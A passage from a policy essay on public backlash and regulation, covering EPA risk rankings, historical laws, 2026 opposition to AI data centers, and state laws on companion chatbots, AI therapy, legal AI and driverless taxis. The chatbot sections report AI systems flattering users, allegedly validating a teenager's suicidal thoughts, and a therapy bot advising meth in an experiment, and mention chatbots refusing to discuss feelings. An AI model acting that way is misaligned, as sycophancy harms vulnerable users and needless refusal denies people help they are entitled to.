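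The priorities of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also reflected public concern. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of its senior managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems, considering cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and "welfare" losses such as damaged crops. According to EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), which summarizes the resulting report, *Unfinished Business*, Congress and the agency were paying most attention to the problems that worried the public, which were often not the ones the staff considered most serious.

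The public and EPA staff disagreed most about hazardous waste. EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) compares the staff's rankings with polls from 1984 to 1986. The public ranked chemical waste first among 15 problems, indoor air pollution tenth and global warming last. EPA staff ranked waste sites as a medium or low risk because relatively few people lived near one. They considered indoor air pollution a high risk to health and global warming a high risk to the environment. In the polls, 76 percent called chemical waste one of the most serious environmental problems, but only 16 percent thought any was close enough to threaten their own health.

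GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, cites a forecast that yearly costs related to Superfund, the programme to clean up abandoned waste sites, would rise from $683 million in 1987 to more than $8 billion in 2000. The auditors urged the EPA and Congress to move resources towards more serious risks.

These figures don't prove that the government was wasting its money. The EPA staff ranked only the risk that remained after existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the government was already dealing with it. The environmental newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News noted this. The staff also left out the cost of reducing each risk, and often had to rely on judgement because the data were poor.

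A deeper objection is that the public may care about things that death counts leave out. Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA at the time, acknowledged that his staff had ignored whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly shared. When a factory pollutes a family's well, the family has not chosen the risk and gets nothing in return. It is reasonable for them to be angrier about that risk than about an equal one from driving, and for the law to treat the two differently.

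This is a good defence of only some of the public's priorities. Consent and fairness are moral considerations, but unfamiliarity is mostly a reason to find out more. Fairness also applies to the people whom a rule puts at risk. Germans who breathed extra coal smoke after the reactor closures had not consented to it, and they were harder to identify than the people living next to a reactor.

### Broad claims about fear and protest

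In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes the strongest general case against backlash laws. He argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws entrench incumbents. He would rather leave most problems to courts, which can apply existing principles such as negligence to them.

His historical examples support the first part of this argument better than the second. The English Crown licensed printers mainly to protect its own authority. Critics accused novels and magazines of rotting people's minds, but he describes no law that protected an older business from them. Comic-book publishers adopted a strict code in 1954 because they feared government regulation, so that restriction was not a law.

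Lifts are a better example. In 1901 Minnesota required licensed lift operators in cities of more than 50,000 people, which suited the operators' union. New York banned women from operating lifts before 7 a.m., and some women complained that the real purpose was to give their jobs to men. But early lifts were dangerous, and other laws required safety clutches and automatic doors. Dickinson doesn't compare accidents before and after these laws, so his account can't show whether they were worth having.

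Dickinson's best evidence comes from recent internet laws. Bluesky, a small social network, left Mississippi after the state required platforms to check users' ages, while its largest competitors could more easily afford to comply. He also describes how lobbyists helped soften California's 2018 privacy law, although he accepts that the law "did meaningfully expand user rights."

The thirteen laws support a weaker version of his claim. Incumbents often gained, but only the margarine tax clearly protected them for decades, and several of the laws also made people safer. Courts would have been a poor substitute for some of these laws, because courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and a person with skin cancer could never have shown which company's CFCs were responsible.

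Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) claims nearly the opposite, that policymakers typically respond to public alarm with new rules based on documented evidence. It mentions cars, television and the internet but doesn't examine the laws that followed. The margarine tax and Europe's GM moratorium are clear exceptions to its claim.

The author of the 2023 study of Europe's GM protests also surveyed protests against six technologies, spending only a few hours on each. The survey disputes the view that valuable technologies always spread, and gives rough estimates of how much protest raised the chance of a restriction:

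| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Europe's GM moratorium | 30 to 50 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5 to 25 |
| Tighter ozone treaty from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

In these four cases, protest seems to have made the most difference where the restriction did the least good. One possible reason is that strong evidence persuades officials and companies to act without much outside pressure, so campaigners are decisive mainly when the evidence is weak. The pattern does not always hold. The survey's estimate of protest's effect is even higher, at 40 to 70 points, for some of Britain's 2019 climate commitments.

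### Alarms without laws, and hazards without rules

Thirteen laws are enough to disprove a claim about all backlash laws, since that takes only one exception. They can't show how often such laws succeed, because they weren't chosen at random and are mostly famous American and European cases that left good records.

The sample also leaves out cases in which public alarm never led to a law, which may be the usual outcome. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, argues that the US Congress rarely passes new laws for new technologies. In 2007 Facebook began telling users what their friends had bought on other websites. Nearly 70,000 people signed a petition, others sued, and the company eventually closed the feature and paid $9.5 million, without a new law. Successful protests are also easy to overlook, because a technology that companies abandoned early can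 seem in hindsight as if it would have failed anyway.

The most serious omission is hazards that governments left alone for too long. Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco made money for incumbents for decades because the rules were weak or missing.

Leaded petrol provoked a backlash in 1924, when five workers died after making the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery and several cities and states stopped its sale. In 1926 a government-appointed committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. According to the Wilson Quarterly (1987), even the Clean Air Act of 1970 gave airborne lead no higher priority than smog, which was much less dangerous. The United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for cars until 1996.

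Doctors had linked asbestos to fatal lung disease by the 1920s, but the EPA first tried to ban most uses in 1989. A federal court overturned most of that ban two years later, and the agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024. The delay was deadly and expensive. Based on forecasts that GAO cites, removing or containing asbestos would cost more than $650 million a year by 2000.

Tobacco is the clearest case in which evidence of harm was not enough to bring prompt regulation. Large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, but cigarette companies disputed the science for decades, and Congress did not give the FDA authority over cigarettes until 2009. Smoking was familiar, and people saw it as a choice, so it had few of the qualities that, according to Slovic, alarm people most. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law, while some of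 its main competitors opposed it. Philip Morris had profited from weak regulation for half a century, and its competitors feared that the law's limits on advertising would help it keep its lead.

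## The campaign against AI data centers

A data center is a building full of computers. AI companies need very large ones to train their models and run them for users. The computers use a great deal of electricity and give off heat, so the building also needs cooling equipment and often water. Residents who worry about AI can attend a meeting about a data center next door, but not one about how a company trains its models.

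Data centers also fit Slovic's account of which risks alarm people, because the neighbours didn't choose the risk and most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Fortune (2026) described towns learning from each other's disputes, and angry crowds at municipal meetings that used to be quiet. By the spring of 2026, opposition groups were active in 49 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Politicians of both parties joined the opposition. OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said residents should not pay "one dime more" for utilities, and that the legislature passed limits on data centers' water and energy use.

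### What residents object to

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' main worries as electricity, water, land and noise. The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) adds secret deals between developers and officials. Some of these complaints have better evidence than others.

**Electricity bills.** A data center can raise other customers' bills if the utility builds power lines or plants for it and spreads the cost over all its customers. If the upgrades cost $60 million a year and the utility has a million customers, an even split adds $60 to each customer's yearly bill. A data center can also lower bills if it pays the utility more than it adds in costs, because the surplus helps pay for the existing grid. Whether bills rise or fall depends largely on the rates that regulators set.

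In May 2026, data centers seeking nearly 12 gigawatts of power were waiting to connect to the grid in New York. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers never build some of the projects in such queues, so the figure shows pressure on the grid but doesn't show that anyone's bill has risen. In a press release on readMedia, *Governor Hochul* (2026), environmental campaigners cite a Harvard analysis as evidence that households are already paying for some of the technology companies' power.

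*Local Opposition Blocks $68 Billion in US AI Data Centers* (Mills, 2026) cites Google's report that its data centers used about 7.7 billion gallons of water worldwide in 2024. That is about 21 million gallons a day, roughly what a quarter of a million Americans use at home. It is a small amount for a company of Google's size. But a significant share came from areas where water was already fairly scarce, and a worldwide total can't show whether one town's supply is at risk.

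Data centers' cooling systems and backup generators are loud. How much the noise bothers people depends on the equipment and the distance to the nearest house. Complaints about the noise are much easier to find than measurements of it.

Some developers ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may learn about a project only when it is nearly settled. Lawmakers in several states have tried to ban or limit these agreements. Secrecy makes the other complaints about a project harder to check, though it doesn't prove that the project is harmful.

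Mills reports that a lobbyist for Virginia's home builders told a hearing that data centers were outbidding housing developers, and that land in some Texas markets had risen from $40,000 to $300,000 an acre. Home builders have a commercial reason to complain because they compete for the same land, while farmers who sell at the higher price presumably don't object.

Data centers also bring construction jobs and property taxes, which is why many towns used to compete for them.

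### What the states passed

In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) counted about 473 bills on data centers in the 2026 sessions of state legislatures and Congress. He does this work for an environmental justice group, so he is not a neutral observer. Only 11 percent of the bills offered or increased incentives for data centers, down from 32 percent in his previous count. Almost 90 percent tried to address or investigate the problems data centers cause.

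Far fewer became law. By the end of July 2026, states had enacted 47 of the measures, and Congress had enacted none:

- 16 imposed new rules on data centers.
- 9 reduced existing incentives.
- 12 included collecting data or ordering a study.
- 2 increased incentives, and both of these dated from April 2025.

Maine's legislature went further and approved a pause on most new data centers, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026. New Jersey chose a narrower approach in July. One of its three new laws created a separate process for setting data centers' electricity rates, and another required utilities to get state approval for some transmission projects that customers pay for.

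Bernard also found that the state bills contained almost no concern about AI as a product, although that concern motivates some of the activists. State lawmakers treated a data center as a large building that uses power and water, whatever its computers were doing. They had practical reasons to do so, since states already regulate utilities and environmental permits, and towns already control zoning. Officials could therefore act on complaints about data centers without deciding anything about AI.

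Even a strict state law on data centers usually does nothing to make an AI model safer. A limit on megawatts applies equally to a company that tests its models carefully and one that doesn't. Of the 43 bills on data centers in Congress, at least 13 mentioned AI in their titles and only 14 proposed new regulations.

### The local votes of November 2026

On November 3, voters chose the side that favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests about data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The approved measures included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

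Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. The places that voted were not a random sample, since several votes concerned a particular site or developer. More than half of the contests were in Ohio, but opposition there extends beyond the towns that voted. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the issue also helped shape important races for Congress.

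Some of the bans have little immediate effect. In Monterey Park, California, where residents had complained about noise, air pollution and electricity rates, the developer withdrew before the public voted for a ban. An activist quoted in Governing valued the ban because future city councils could not overturn it. That also makes the ban harder to correct, because the city would need another public vote to allow even a future design that was quieter and used little water.

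### New York's moratorium

New York has the first statewide moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a weaker version than the one the legislature had passed. The bill passed the Senate 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Hochul issued an executive order on July 14 instead of signing the bill. One of her staff called the order the fastest way to act while negotiations continued. The table is based mainly on Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

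| | Governor's order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed July 14, 2026 | Passed June 4, 2026 |
| Smallest data center covered | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| What it pauses | State environmental permits that officials have discretion to refuse | Certain permits for large data centers |
| Length | Until the state finishes an environmental study, with no fixed deadline | One year |
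| Other terms | Guidance for towns negotiating benefits from developers | Separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, and public hearings |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Not signed |

Fifty megawatts would supply about 40,000 American homes. The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. It also doesn't apply to projects whose applications were complete before July 14 or projects that need only local permits.

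Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) describes the pause as lasting up to a year, but a year is only the governor's estimate of how long the study will take. DataBank avoided the pause because its planned expansion in Orangetown needs just 15 megawatts. The Rockland County Business Journal reports that the town's planning board then demanded a deeper environmental review of its own.

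The legislature's bill was still on its way to the governor on December 2, and lawmakers were campaigning for her to sign it, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). The bill's separate rates would probably help households more than a long pause, because a rate can settle who pays for new power lines, while a pause only delays that decision.

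Turner Lee and West (2026) make this point more broadly in the title of their Brookings piece, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. A moratorium can still be useful if officials use the time to write good rules. New York's order at least requires a study of the grid, water supply, air quality and effects on nearby communities.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The main attempt to link data centers to the safety of AI itself is a federal bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. They announced it in March 2026 as a pause to protect "the safety of humanity" (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 (Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

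The text of Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI computers. Companies could not start, continue or upgrade such a site until Congress had passed laws that met three sets of conditions:

1. **Safety.** The government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
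2. **Work.** Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares the wealth that AI companies create.
3. **Data centers.** New sites do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, they receive no subsidies, they create union jobs, and affected communities can reject them.

The new laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Meanwhile, the United States would stop exporting computer hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have laws that broad, so this would ban nearly all such exports.

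The safety condition puts the burden of proof on companies, as American drug law does, and is much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than anything in the state bills. But the bill stops construction to pressure Congress and doesn't create the review system itself. During the halt, companies could keep training and releasing models with the computers they already have.

Combining the three sets of conditions could attract a wider coalition, because unions, environmentalists and people afraid of AI would all have something to gain. It could also keep the halt in place long after Congress had dealt with safety, since lawmakers might agree on a testing system within a year but argue about job losses for ten years.

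The bill has little chance of passing soon. In March the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS News, 2026). Democrats have since won both chambers, but the bill expires with the current Congress in January 2027, and a president who supports data centers could veto a new version.

### Who gains from the restrictions

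The four-question test gives different results for electricity rate rules and bans. Higher bills are a plausible hazard that regulators can measure, and a rule that makes data centers pay for their own power lines addresses it directly. Households gain, or at least avoid a loss. Even the Trump administration supports the principle that data centers should pay, through a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. A ban protects the neighbours from noise and prevents a dispute over their water supply, but the town loses the tax revenue, and a developer who builds elsewhere may cause the same problems there.

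Companies that already own data centers may gain from bans and moratoriums. New York's order leaves existing sites alone and exempts completed applications, which resembles the grandfather clauses that Yandle associated with bootleggers. If a company spends $1.50 an hour to supply computing power and a shortage pushes the rent from $2 to $2.50, its profit doubles without any new investment. A start-up with no data center has to pay the higher rent.

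There is little sign that the largest companies want construction halted. They plan to expand the fastest, so they have the most to lose. The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, criticized the Monterey Park ban. In November, AI companies' shares fell as investors considered the risk of slower construction, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving to 2029* (2026). If investors had expected scarcity to make these companies richer, the shares should have risen. As with the 1962 drug amendments, the most likely result is that large companies gain an advantage over small ones but may end up worse off themselves.

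The restrictions could also create new risks. Several bills would make data centers supply some of their own power to protect other customers. If a developer does this by building a gas plant on site, electricity rates may stay lower while the air nearby gets worse. Some of the bills avoid this by requiring clean power.

### Do local halts slow frontier training?

Training frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, takes enormous computing power. A shortage of data centers could therefore slow their development, whether or not local opponents intend this. Two sets of figures give very different impressions of how much construction the opposition has stopped.

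Data Center Watch found that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. It counted another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, assessed more than 300 local moratoriums project by project and expected them to delay just three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026).

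Data Center Watch counts every kind of local opposition, while SemiAnalysis counted only formal moratoriums. Developers had planned about 21 gigawatts in the areas with moratoriums, and SemiAnalysis expected delays to only 2.3 gigawatts of that. Most of the moratoriums didn't cover the planned project's site, didn't affect the permit it needed, or weren't in force at the relevant time. The SemiAnalysis figure is the better guide to computing capacity, because a developer that loses one site can often use another.

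The delayed capacity equals about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027, or roughly three weeks of construction at that year's pace. Local halts can delay little more of the capacity due in 2027. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) found in the SemiAnalysis report *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that about three-quarters of that capacity in the top 20 states was already under construction.

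The year 2028 is less certain. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, but builders haven't started on most of it. They call a permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to construction nationwide, and the audit of local moratoriums didn't include that freeze. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) shows how much power state governments have over the plans. The 41 percent is an upper limit, not a forecast, because many of those governors may choose new rules instead of a pause. Thomas doesn't expect the boom to end.

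Morgan Stanley's estimate is much lower. The bank expects about five gigawatts of American capacity to open in 2029, a year late. That is 8 percent of SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2028, or about one month of construction.

A developer's easiest response to a local halt is to move to another state, at least while most states still allow large projects. Moving gets harder as restrictions spread, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that governments increasingly adopt restrictions before any developer has proposed a project.

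Moving abroad would be slower. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add about 50 gigawatts in 2027, with only about 12 of those outside the United States. To replace a large American shortfall, other countries would have to build far more than they now plan. Some also have their own moratoriums, and power shortages are delaying even more projects than the moratoriums are, according to *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026).

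A shortage of computing power wouldn't necessarily affect frontier training first. A company can raise prices, limit customers' usage, or drop smaller projects, and keep its best computers for the next model. The largest developers can also outbid smaller ones for whatever is available. A delay of a few weeks in total capacity could therefore barely delay the most advanced models.

The Sanders bill would halt data center construction nationwide, including work already under way on roughly 25 gigawatts due in 2027 in the top 20 states. Developers couldn't avoid the halt by moving to another state, and the bill's export ban would make it hard to use American chips abroad. The bill would probably slow frontier training in the United States within a year or two. It would also give Chinese chipmakers, which it could not restrict, a large new market in the countries that could no longer buy American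 hardware.

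## Laws on chatbots, driverless cars and professional work

State data center laws mostly apply regardless of what the computers are used for. Other state laws and proposals regulate AI products directly, including chatbots that children talk to, AI that does the work of therapists and other professionals, and driverless taxis. In each case, it is fairly easy to identify both the hazard and the people who could profit from a rule.

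### Companion chatbots for children

A companion chatbot talks like a person and can keep up a relationship with its user over many conversations. Companies market some, such as Character.AI's, for friendship or romance, but California's legal definition can also cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. About half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, and 11 percent use them daily, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators.

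Lawsuits by bereaved parents made chatbots a political issue. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking them for help. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), who wrote one of the California bills, reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, alleging that it hurt children and deceived adults.

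Even complete chat records can't show whether a teenager who died would have survived if they had never used the chatbot. The Setzer case settled before a trial could examine that question, after the judge had rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence. OpenAI's data suggest that about 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users may show signs of psychosis or mania, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many of these people would have had the symptoms anyway.

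The evidence on how a chatbot could do harm is better. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which rewards flattery and agreement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people's answers did. After a single conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel or repair it. They also trusted the chatbot more, which gives companies a reason not to fix the problem. The hazard is probably real, but nobody knows how large it is. Findings about quarrels are weak evidence about suicide, and the committee acknowledges that the full effects on children are unknown.

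The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July. The table compares California's first law with the two most comprehensive later ones.

| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | New York |
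|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | October 13, 2025 | September 10, 2026 | October 28, 2026 |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force, with yearly reports from July 2027 | Main duties start July 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Main requirements | A plan for responding to suicidal users, and for known minors a reminder every three hours to take a break | Risk assessments, independent audits, time limits and parental controls | Age checks and a ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature |
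| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Public prosecutors and injured children can sue | The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025 because he thought it could keep minors off chatbots altogether. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, instead changes how chatbots work for minors. Unless a parent changes the settings, it limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day and turns off the chatbot's memory of past conversations (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Companies must take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

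The law's rule on warning parents is weaker than some reports suggest. CalMatters, a news organization, reported that companies would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm. An earlier draft required an alert within 12 hours when a child with a linked account faced a substantial risk. Under the final text, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat can either tell the parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that conversations with its chatbot have led a child to serious self-harm.

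It is too early to know whether these laws work. SB 243's reports will include the number of times companies referred users to crisis services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. That number could rise because more users are in distress or because chatbots have become better at detecting distress, so it will be as hard to interpret as the GDPR's breach reports. Lawsuits also complicate comparisons of harm before and after the laws, because some of the improvement may have come before the new rules. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 in October 2025, and OpenAI announced parental controls and distress alerts after the Raine family sued.

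Large AI companies may gain from SB 1119. OpenAI supported the bill. It had earlier proposed a ballot measure with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, but the two dropped it after other child safety groups objected. A trade group, the American Innovators Network, argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, although in its letter, CalChamber (2026), the coalition welcomed the use of an existing age-check system.

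A small company can limit its costs by not admitting children, which lets it avoid most of the duties. But if many small companies do this, only the few companies that can afford the audits will serve teenagers. This could strengthen leading firms, even though grieving parents, not OpenAI, pushed for a law.

The new rules could also cause harm. Age checks can lead companies to collect more personal data, although New York requires them to delete it afterwards. A lonely teenager who reaches the time limit might call a friend or switch to a chatbot with no safeguards. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings at all.

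### AI therapy

On August 1, 2025, Illinois became one of the first states to ban therapy by AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation for companies that offer AI therapy to the public. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist would, even under supervision. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

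Other states have followed, though counts differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The list in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) has six states, omitting Colorado and Maine and adding Utah, which regulates mental-health chatbots but does not ban them. In 2026, California legislators debated a bill that would require a licensed professional to validate an AI system's advice (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*).

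Illinois had only modest evidence of harm. In *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state's licensing department, IDFPR, cited a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth to get through this week" to a recovering addict. The addict was fictional, and researchers had trained the chatbot to win users' approval as part of an experiment. The experiment showed that this kind of training can be dangerous, but it did not measure how often therapy apps on the market give such advice.

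The law's supporters were unusually open about the professional interest. The department said in its announcement that the law would protect patients and also "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". It had worked on the bill with the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. The chapter's own announcement, NASW-IL (2025), called the law "a win for our profession, for our clients", and for safe and ethical care. The state's medical society and the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois also supported it, and both chambers passed it unanimously. The civil liberties group had no obvious financial interest, so support for the law was not limited to professions protecting themselves.

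The economist Edoardo Campanella predicted something like this in 2023. In DT Next's *Age of disruption*, he compares modern professional bodies with medieval guilds, which certified skill but also kept out competitors. He argues that guilds fought inventions that replaced their members and usually accepted those that made members more productive. (He goes too far in blaming scribes' guilds for keeping printing rare until the eighteenth century, since European presses had produced millions of books by 1500.) The Illinois law draws almost exactly this line, since it lets therapists use AI for paperwork but doesn't let AI replace them.

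Lawmakers could draw the same line for safety reasons, because paperwork errors are usually less dangerous than bad advice to someone in crisis, and a client can complain to a licensing board about a human therapist. But a rule meant only to protect people would normally let a developer prove that its product was safe. SB 1119, for example, lets a chatbot diagnose or treat children if its makers designed it for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The Illinois law has no such exception, so a chatbot that performed as well as a good therapist in trials would still be illegal there.

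Many people who would use a chatbot can't get a therapist. More than 100 million Americans live in areas that the federal government considers short of mental health professionals. NASW-IL calls the idea that AI can fill this shortage "a dangerous myth", and an Illinois legislator quoted by the Illinois House Democrats argued that no saving justifies replacing skilled care. Both compare a chatbot with a qualified therapist, but for someone on a six-month waiting list, the alternative to a chatbot may be no treatment, and the Illinois act did not fund more therapists.

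Some evidence suggests that these people are losing something useful. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot designed by researchers at Dartmouth College, participants with depression reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average, a much larger improvement than among people on a waiting list. But the trial had only 210 participants, the researchers were testing their own product, and staff watched for dangerous conversations. The result supports allowing carefully tested chatbots under supervision, but not every app marketed as a therapist.

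The law may also push people towards riskier products. Slingshot AI stopped offering its therapy app, Ash, in Illinois, but residents can still discuss their problems with ChatGPT, which doesn't claim to be a therapist. NASW-IL believes the law covers any chatbot that offers advice or emotional support in a therapeutic manner. The text is less clear, because it defines therapeutic communication as taking place in a clinical or professional setting. If regulators read it narrowly, the ban will apply to specialized apps but not to ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case.

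### Medicine and law

A California law in force since 2025 shows how a rule can help a profession without taking much from the public. It bars health insurers from using AI alone to deny treatment as medically unnecessary, and requires a licensed professional to make that decision. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, and doctors gained some influence over insurers. Patients gained too, because the law does not stop software from approving treatment quickly. Insurers have to pay for more human reviews, which may raise premiums slightly.

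The main restriction on AI in legal work long predates the technology. States prohibit practising law without a licence, and a chatbot that advises a tenant on an eviction may break the same rules. Bad legal advice can lead to someone losing their home. The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", because the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. But a licence doesn't by itself prevent AI errors. In 2023 a federal judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

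Poor clients lose most from a broad ban on legal chatbots. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated that low-income Americans received no help or too little help with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. The DoNotPay case suggests a better approach, because the Federal Trade Commission penalized the company for making an untested claim and did not reserve the work for lawyers.

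### Driverless taxis

The danger from driverless taxis is much easier to measure. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a San Francisco pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later closed the taxi service.

The Boston City Council held a hearing on driverless cars in July 2025, when councillors were proposing to require a study of their effects and a human safety operator in every vehicle. The Teamsters, a union representing many professional drivers, supported the restrictions. An older New York law requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow some driverless taxi services outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. The New York Taxi Workers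 Alliance had opposed it. California's legislature twice passed Teamsters-backed bills to require human operators in heavy driverless trucks, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

Most of the safety evidence concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Its researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re separately compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had two injury claims, compared with 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

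Waymo took part in both studies, which is a reason for caution. But the company can't easily hide insurance claims, because they come from people who want money from it, and the differences are too large for a small bias to explain. The more serious limitation is that Waymo did most of this driving in warm places such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The results are weak evidence of how its cars would handle a Boston snowstorm, or of how safe other companies' cars are. The distance driven, 56.7 million miles, is also too short to compare deaths, since Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles and ordinary driving over that distance would produce fewer than one.

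A human operator makes sense while a company is testing a car in a new city. A permanent operator might not help, because people are bad at watching a machine that they almost never have to correct. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at a phone.

The operator rule would protect drivers from competition very effectively, because a taxi that needs both a computer and a paid attendant costs more to run than an ordinary one. As with the margarine tax, the main beneficiaries would be the new product's established rivals. The rule would also keep people in human-driven cars. If Swiss Re's result held in Boston, each million miles that people drove in place of Waymo's cars would lead to about one extra injury claim. The effect would be smaller if some driverless rides replaced bus journeys and put more cars on the road.

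### When a law protects workers

Drivers have a good case for slowing the spread of driverless taxis, even if the taxis are safe. Many have borrowed money for a vehicle or a taxi licence expecting the work to last, and a 55-year-old driver may not find another job that pays as well. Passengers and technology companies would get most of the benefits, while drivers would bear much of the loss. A legislature can reasonably decide that a slower change is fairer, just as it can pay farmers after a drought.

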